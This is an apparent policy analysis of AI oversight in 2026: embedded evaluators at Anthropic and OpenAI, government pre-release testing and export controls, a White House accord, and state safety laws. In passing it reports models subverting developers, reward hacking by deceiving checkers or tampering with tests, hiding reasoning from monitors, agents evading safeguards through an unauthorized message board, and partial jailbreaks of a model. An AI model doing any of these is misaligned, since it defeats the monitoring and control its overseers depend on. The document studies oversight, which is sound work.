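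METR was the only evaluator with the top level of access in October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic had presented Accenture a month earlier as an evaluator with access comparable to an employee's, but Accenture was still at an early stage with more limited rights. METR had no commercial relationship with Anthropic, so its better terms should reassure people who worried that Anthropic would rely on a business partner.

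METR's staff still can't see customer data, legally privileged communications or, in general, the models' architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share such details, after an internal review, when they are important to an assessment. The six are bound by confidentiality agreements, and METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects don't have access to the same information.

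These precautions are reasonable, but a model's architecture can affect its safety. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters about a key sticking point: information a company regards as valuable intellectual property may also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. For example, a change in a model's design might make its reasoning harder to monitor. METR would then have to persuade Anthropic to let it see the design before it could explain the problem.

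### OpenAI's pilot and its four agreements

OpenAI had tried a small version of embedded evaluation before Altman made his pledge. From July 21 to August 11, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak with some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and kept the devices it lent them in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

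On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations for what it calls a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, they may get access to model versions saved during training, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to the researchers responsible. Each organization covers a different subject.

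Apollo Research is examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. METR is looking for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR can choose its priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit, has six weeks to assess whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and broad enough. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping monitor and debug training runs.

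Goodfire's work is the furthest from an independent check. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his thezvi post that this looked to him much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire may do useful safety research, but outsiders will learn little from it about whether to trust OpenAI.

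METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and had also asked to analyze internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower than METR's proposal, and Nathan Calvin called the result "extremely narrow." OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of the company's monitoring but haven't settled its scope.

Mowshowitz welcomed all four projects, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start them. He mainly objected that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was the first task Amodei had given embedded evaluators, and Altman had endorsed the idea. An evaluator could finish any of the four projects without learning whether OpenAI had skipped a required safety review.

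### Comparing METR's terms with Apollo's

Anthropic took in a team of six from METR and OpenAI took in a team of six from Apollo, but the two teams work under very different terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Amodei promised permanent evaluators | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Four claims about models working against their developers |
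| Talking to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | Apollo has approved contacts and must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
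| Response to redactions | METR may say publicly whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo's four claims concern "subversion," meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. The first is that training did not encourage it. Apollo can search training data and records for cases where a model earned a reward by deceiving a checker or tampering with a test, since a model that is rewarded for this in training may do it again later. The second is that strong evaluations and red-teaming don't elicit subversion. The third is that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's own staff were using them. The fourth is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

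The claim about detection matters a great deal for interpreting monitoring results. Suppose OpenAI's monitors had flagged no attempts at subversion during several months of internal use. That would be good evidence that there were none only if a model planning something harmful had to write its plan where a monitor could read it. If the model could plan without leaving a readable trace, the monitors would have reported nothing either way. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detection. Each will describe its methods and limitations, including any questions that Apollo couldn't assess.

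Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to tell Apollo that colleagues ignored several alerts during a training run. If the engineer isn't one of the approved contacts, Apollo's rules require it to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, and the engineer may then decide to say nothing.

If the engineer is an approved contact, Apollo can hear the engineer's account but still needs either OpenAI's attestation or proof of its own before publishing it. The monitoring records Apollo can already see might supply that proof. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Even if Apollo finds the alerts in the records, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details. In the worst case, readers would learn that Apollo had reached an unfavorable conclusion, or couldn't reach one, but not why.

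OpenAI has a fair argument for requiring confirmation. The engineer might be mistaken or missing information, and outsiders can hold the company accountable if a formal statement later proves false. Requiring approval for contacts is harder to defend. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR, in a story republished by Boise State Public Radio, that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Evaluators who mostly meet people on an agreed list are less likely to hear about a problem that the company hasn't noticed or would prefer not to discuss.

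Von Arx regarded the evaluators' lack of access to OpenAI's internal messages as another glaring omission. Evaluators could learn from those messages whether staff had raised a concern before a release and how their managers responded, which they might not learn from interviews months later. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with people outside the approved list and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both Ahmad and Von Arx could be right, since Apollo may see a lot of technical material but still learn little about how people at OpenAI make decisions.

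At Anthropic, the engineer could speak to METR as freely as to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about the excluded subjects. METR could then publish its view of how the company had handled the alerts. Anthropic could remove details in its fixed categories, and METR could tell readers if it thought the company had removed too much. These terms fall short of the complete freedom from editorial control that Amodei had promised, but they come much closer to his pledge than Apollo's terms come to Altman's.

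### The October dismissals

Employees also have to feel safe speaking to evaluators, and a dispute at OpenAI in October made that harder. The company fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article, reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

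OpenAI disputed this, saying it remained committed to embedding assessors and was finalizing contracts with them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result.

All three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to Mowshowitz. After OpenAI announced its November agreements, they said the company was retreating from Altman's promise and that the new arrangement made it easy to hide things. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why they were still negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

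The public evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI fired the three employees. They may have broken legitimate rules, since a company that lets outsiders in still has to protect its secrets. But employees deciding whether to talk to Apollo don't know the details either. They know that three people who worked with evaluators lost their jobs over how they handled information, and they may well keep quiet. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an evaluator and protecting anyone who follows them.

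### Who pays METR, and what else it depends on

The Straits Times reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The newspaper also reports that METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That addresses direct payment but doesn't fully answer Sacks, because a donor can have a stake in Anthropic without working there, and evaluators can find it hard to criticize people they know.

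In August 2026, METR announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million in six months, a large sum for a nonprofit of its kind. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the larger one includes building a new business, but they suggest why Anthropic might turn to a commercial partner. Few independent evaluators could grow that fast. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is partly money and that evaluators need a viable business model.

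Six people may be too few even with good access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that a team of that size would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while also trying to design its own tests. He notes that large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have teams of resident examiners and decades of established process. He still prefers six evaluators to none, but advises treating their findings as those of a pilot. John Strand, who owns another security firm, is more enthusiastic and hopes the practice will become standard.

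METR also depends on companies for access, which donors can't provide. It ran a pilot assessment of several developers early in 2026. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave silently at any time and that it had avoided some unflattering claims to protect its working relationships.

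METR stood by its conclusions and asked for clearer standards on what companies must disclose next time. Nothing here suggests that it published anything false, but the public would have benefited from knowing which company was doing worst, and METR had reason to fear losing access if it named that company. Anthropic's new terms reduce this problem by giving METR a right to publish, though Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports METR's promise that its report will openly describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work.

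### What METR's earlier reviews found

METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. In a review published on May 8, METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

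Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, its questions weren't detailed enough and their framing could have affected the answers. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such surveys inaccurately, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no." METR also objected to Anthropic's argument, because AI could make research much faster, and so more dangerous, well before it could do all the work by itself.

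METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but Anthropic hadn't shown that it was justified. METR said it would probably disagree if it had to rely only on the report. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

The review also led Anthropic to prepare changes. METR published assessments of both the original report and an updated version, and recommended reading the assessment of the original first. METR (2026) had done the same in March with two versions of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. Publishing both assessments lets readers see how strong Anthropic's evidence was before an outsider criticized it.

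METR wrote these reviews from documents that Anthropic had chosen to share, including some that weren't public. The six people now inside should be able to ask for the original survey responses, or talk to the staff who gave them, before Anthropic finishes its next report.

### Evaluators cannot stop a release

No evaluator in either program can delay or stop a release. Anthropic and OpenAI can each release a model before an assessment is finished, or after an evaluator has concluded that the safety case is weak. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic intends to keep training and releasing frontier models while it works with evaluators.

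When METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate in the May review, people were already using Opus 4.6. If METR's other evidence had instead suggested that the model was dangerous, METR could have published a warning and urged Anthropic to act, but Anthropic would have decided whether to withdraw the model.

Timing is likely to remain a problem. Apollo's four months at OpenAI extend into 2027, and a frontier company may release several models in that time. Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so outsiders may not learn of a problem until after a release, if at all. OpenAI and Transluce hope to do a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

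Evaluators may still influence those decisions indirectly, through bad publicity or through the company's internal reviews. OpenAI describes the assessments as a complement to its safety cases, so a bad finding could lead its reviewers to hold a model back. But this influence depends on how the company responds, and will be weakest when the company is under the most pressure to release.

Amodei now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would also require risk assessments, testing and auditing, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. Under such a law, a developer could no longer end the arrangement when an evaluator became inconvenient, so evaluators could criticize the company without worrying that it would shut them out.

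## Voluntary agreements with governments

Governments also test frontier models, but in the United States and Britain they mostly do so with the developer's permission, as outside evaluators do. The main testing bodies are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute. Both can examine a model before release and tell the developer what they found, but neither can order the developer to fix a problem or postpone the release.

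### Testing by CAISI and the British institute

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name under the Trump administration. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that those agreements left out other frontier developers and didn't provide for any public account of the tests. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

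CAISI focuses on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government rather than as an independent evaluator. CAISI has no statutory basis, but a draft House bill would establish it in law for three years and authorize $100 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

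Each company largely decides how much to share. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Officials would also get access to the safeguards, so they could test both what a model can do and how easily someone could bypass them. Anthropic also offered staff to work with the testers, computing power for their experiments and prompt warning of any serious jailbreak. These terms are generous, but Anthropic could change them.

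The release of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows what can happen after a worrying test result. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. On June 9, the day Anthropic released the model, Xander Davies of the British institute said his team had obtained malicious answers to single questions within a few hours and, after two more days, could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the institute called this "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak.

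Anthropic released Fable 5 even though the institute had made progress toward a complete bypass. The release may have been reasonable, because no tester had found a universal jailbreak and Anthropic doubts that any developer can prevent every narrow one. But a few more days of testing might have shown whether the institute could achieve a complete bypass, and the institute had no way to make Anthropic wait.

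### The June executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking abilities. A May draft reportedly allowed 90 days for the review. The White House withdrew that draft after David Sacks, its former AI adviser, urged the president to reconsider, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The final order allows up to 30 days.

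The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers and officials would choose those partners together, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

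The government sets this capability threshold, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI write their own. It covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has set it sensibly or applied it consistently.

The order also rules out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." A developer can decline to take part. If it does take part, the order gives officials no power to block the model's release, whatever they find, and release remains the default when the 30 days end.

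Officials had until August 1 to work out the details. On August 4 they went through a draft with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the White House did not plan to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The same day, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (MLex, 2026).

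The framework reportedly left out open-weight models, which anyone can download, although Chinese open-weight models were among those that most worried Washington. Fortune (2026) also cited an Axios report that developers would keep models in high-security environments during review, with detailed logs and limits on employees' access. If those limits apply to the developer's own staff, a review would interrupt internal use as well as delay release. That would make the framework stricter in one respect than most laws on frontier AI, but outsiders can't check its wording.

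On September 9, a coalition of 28 organizations asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The coalition ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that favors less regulation. They accepted that the government might have to keep some parts confidential, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

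They have the better argument. The NSA has good reason to hide its test questions, since a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn from them. It's much harder to see why the public shouldn't know which models qualify, who reviews them and what happens when the reviewers find a problem.

### How officials limited two releases in June

The government restricted releases by two companies within weeks of the order, before the voluntary framework existed. It issued a legal directive to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI.

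Anthropic's case began when Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and it resisted, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On June 12, three days after the release, the Commerce Department issued its export-control directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

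The ban on foreign nationals covered those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The company said the government's letter gave no specifics about the national security concern.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company without a general rule. The department relied on a 2018 statute that lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation that lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

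Mayer Brown, a law firm, found several weaknesses in the directive's legal basis. Commerce had never before treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests Commerce may not already have had it. And although the rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, Commerce applied the directive to every foreign person.

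An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority. On June 26, Commerce partly relaxed the directive by allowing Mythos 5 to go to more than 100 US companies and agencies, and on June 30 it lifted the controls entirely. Even an order that lasts only 18 days, as this one did, can badly damage a business before a court decides whether it was lawful.

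Anthropic disputed the evidence as well as the process. It says every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, but if it is right, officials withdrew a widely used model over something people could already do with other models.

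The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but the voluntary arrangement did not require it to say whether it was satisfied. A review that had to end in a recorded decision would have pushed officials to raise their objections before hundreds of millions of people had access.

Later in June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on June 26.

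CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the restrictions, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely the next day. The episode took about two weeks.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented the limit as voluntary, in contrast to the order against Anthropic. Officials don't appear to have cited any law. But when they made the request, Anthropic's two models were offline under a government directive, reportedly after the company had refused to withdraw one of them voluntarily. OpenAI had good reason to suspect that a refusal would go badly, so it consented under pressure, even if its consent may have been legally voluntary.

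OpenAI said it had agreed because this seemed the best way to reach a broad release within weeks, but that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default." According to teiss, Sam Altman thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers."

Lawyers had warned that the executive order could lead to this kind of pressure. Ropes & Gray (2026) thought companies could come to feel they must accept its review periods and trusted partners. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether officials might use early access to extract concessions. Anthropic promised wider access on the day the government lifted its export controls, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the conditions attached to that decision as what Anthropic had to accept to get back online.

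A company can challenge a formal order in court, as Anthropic's customer did, but if it agrees to a request, it has no order to appeal, and the public may never learn what evidence prompted the request.

### The White House accord of September 29

By September the government was under pressure too, after the summer's AI break-ins and with an election approaching. On September 29, Trump met nearly two dozen technology executives for lunch and signed a one-page accord with six of them:

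- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president
- Elon Musk of xAI
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

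The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes nearly all of the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." The accord opens by making every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, then sets out four "layers of controls and audits."

**Internal controls.** Each company should monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It should also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." This last requirement is plainly a response to incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models went beyond their test environments. Monitoring during training is useful because it covers models that haven't been released. But this provision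 sets no capability threshold and doesn't require any particular safeguard when a company finds a dangerous ability.

Under the accord, a team inside the company should make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems. This resembles internal audit at a bank, where one group runs a control and another checks it. The accord doesn't give the team power to stop a training run or require it to be independent of the managers whose work it checks.

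Under the accord, the company should have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the same controls are "operating as intended." National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord doesn't define independence, set qualifications or require anyone to publish the results. So it would not settle the dispute over whether Anthropic's business partner Accenture can also be its embedded evaluator.

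The wording also limits what the auditor has to examine. Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch half of its agents' unauthorized actions, and the monitor catches half. It is operating as intended but is still poor. An auditor could also judge whether the intended performance was good enough, but the accord doesn't require that.

Under the accord, an independent board committee should oversee the people running the controls, receive reports from them and from internal and outside auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. This is probably the most valuable of the four promises, because directors can overrule a chief executive who wants to release a model too soon. But directors also owe duties to shareholders, who may lose money from a delay, and the accord doesn't require the committee to hold a model back when an auditor finds a serious problem.

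The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but the companies commit to the steps whether or not that happens.

### If a company breaks the accord

The accord sets no deadlines and no penalty for breaking it, and no agency supervises compliance. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

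On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the announcement that gave the force a role in enforcing the accord.

A company that never hired an auditor would probably face criticism, and its competitors might object. If it hired one and ignored the findings, outsiders might not know, since it wouldn't have to publish them. The same problem weakened the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. Fortune (2023) noted that some of those commitments called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would do it or who would hold the companies to account.

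One possible route to enforcement is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against businesses that deceive consumers. A company might be penalized for falsely advertising that an independent auditor had approved its controls. That would punish the false statement, not the release of an unsafe model. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over their disclosure and containment practices, but that inquiry began weeks before the accord.

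### The case for voluntary cooperation

Supporters can reasonably argue that the accord is better than waiting for Congress. Zuckerberg called it a "significant positive step" because the leaders of every major American lab had committed to several layers of checks. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also judged the accord positive in many ways but thought it left important questions open.

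Speed is the easiest advantage of voluntary agreements to demonstrate. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 and the government cleared it in about two weeks, while Congress was still debating how a review should work. Voluntary tests can also change as soon as a new danger appears, whereas a detailed statute could be out of date before it takes effect. National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests would stay useful for longer than rules on how to build a model. This is a reason to make rules flexible, but they could still be compulsory.

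Developers also have most of the expertise. Hatheway reports that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Officials who want to understand a new model therefore need its developer's help. Hatheway, however, uses the same figures to argue that governments and donors should fund independent institutes so that the public doesn't have to rely on the companies.

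Voluntary agreements may also encourage candor, because a developer might show a friendly tester a weakness that it would hide from a regulator with the power to ban its product. This argument has been weaker since June 2026, when every developer learned that evidence of a jailbreak can reach the Commerce Department and lead to a model going offline within days. Companies now have some of the reasons to keep quiet that they would have under regulation, without the benefit of published rules on when the government will act.

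The last advantage of voluntary agreements is that useful models don't have to wait for a license. Anthropic warned that demanding perfect resistance to jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments." But Congress could avoid most of the delay by requiring approval only for the most dangerous models and setting a deadline for the decision. The government's voluntary review already has a 30-day limit.

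### The coalition's letter to the Senate

On September 16, two weeks before the accord, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate to argue that voluntary cooperation wasn't enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, whose signers included Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The signers welcomed the companies' recent promises of transparency but said these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

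They asked for safety standards that the government sets and can enforce, and for mandatory independent evaluations both before a company uses a model internally and before it releases one. They pointed to the summer's incidents and said companies hadn't been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. If so, officials who rely on voluntary disclosure may not hear about the most important cases.

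The accord that followed met little of this. It promised independent audits, but it left the companies to choose the auditors, set the standards and decide what to do about bad results.

The events of June strengthen the coalition's argument in a way its letter doesn't mention. The government had no law on frontier models, yet it withdrew one model and held back another without having to meet a published standard of evidence. Anthropic complained about this on the day it shut off Fable, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

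The coalition asked Congress for a federal minimum that would leave states free to go further, because it feared that Congress would replace strong state laws with weaker national ones.

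## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have already enacted some of what the coalition wanted from Congress. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require annual outside audits from 2028. Developers can't withdraw from these duties as they could from a White House accord, but none of the three laws gives an official the power to block a model's release.

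### What developers have to publish

The three statutes share much of their wording, including the same coverage thresholds: 10^26 training operations and, for the heavier duties, $500 million in annual revenue. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer's framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects. Six of them bear most directly on whether a model is safe to release or use:

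- the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies as a result
- how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- its use of outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft
- the risks of internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight

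The other four are industry standards, incident response, internal governance and updates to the framework itself.

SB 53 sets no minimum for any of these ten subjects. A developer could apparently cover outside assessors by stating that it seldom uses them. New York's law, in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects. It doesn't set a minimum either, but the requirement for detail should make a vague framework easier to challenge.

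Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The state keeps these summaries confidential. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold don't need a framework, but they have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses.

The laws differ mainly in their dates, deadlines and penalties. The Illinois column follows SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

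| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
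| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Neither law lets officials reject it because a model is dangerous, so the requirement does not work as a safety license. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

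New York has the most room to tighten its rules without a new statute. A new office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, can add reporting and publication requirements.

### What counts as an incident

A developer doesn't have to report every alarming event. Under all three laws, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but all three use California's high threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The last kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

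The Hugging Face attack fits this definition poorly, because the known harm was to computer systems rather than people. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, describes OpenAI agents that circumvented safeguards and coordinated through an unauthorized message board. That might count as deception if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Outsiders can't use public-records requests to find out whether OpenAI reported the attack, because all three states exempt incident reports.

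Officials might also hear about problems from employees. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The law doesn't expressly protect an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR or Apollo, which is a significant gap after OpenAI's October dismissals.

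### Enforcing a company's own thresholds

SB 53 lets each large developer set its own capability thresholds but requires the developer to follow them. A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can face a civil penalty, which only the Attorney General can seek. Thresholds that used to be voluntary are therefore legally binding for as long as they stay in the framework.

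Suppose two developers have the same framework in early 2028. Under it, if a model gives novices real help in making a pathogen, the company won't release the model until outside testers have examined the filters that block dangerous biology requests. In March, each company finds that its new model has crossed the threshold, but the testers need another month.

The first developer releases its model on April 1 without waiting. This breaks its framework, so the attorneys general of all three states could sue, unless Congress has overridden the state laws by then. If the developer's release report falsely claims that it followed the framework, that could be a further violation. The laws provide for fines but not for an order withdrawing the model, so people could go on using it. Fines for one first violation in each state would total at most $3 million. A company with $500 million in annual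 revenue earns that in a little over two days, and the leading developers earn it much faster. The total could be higher if a court found several violations, but the statutes don't explain how to count them.

The second developer deletes the promise of outside testing from its framework on March 30 and releases its model on April 1. The release complies with the framework as it stood that day. The developer has until April 29, four weeks after the release, to publish the new version and a justification. An attorney general might argue that a change takes effect only when the company publishes it, but the 30-day allowance suggests that it takes effect earlier.

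The justification has to be honest, because the laws forbid materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to persuade anyone. The company could write, for example, that its competitors had already released similar models.

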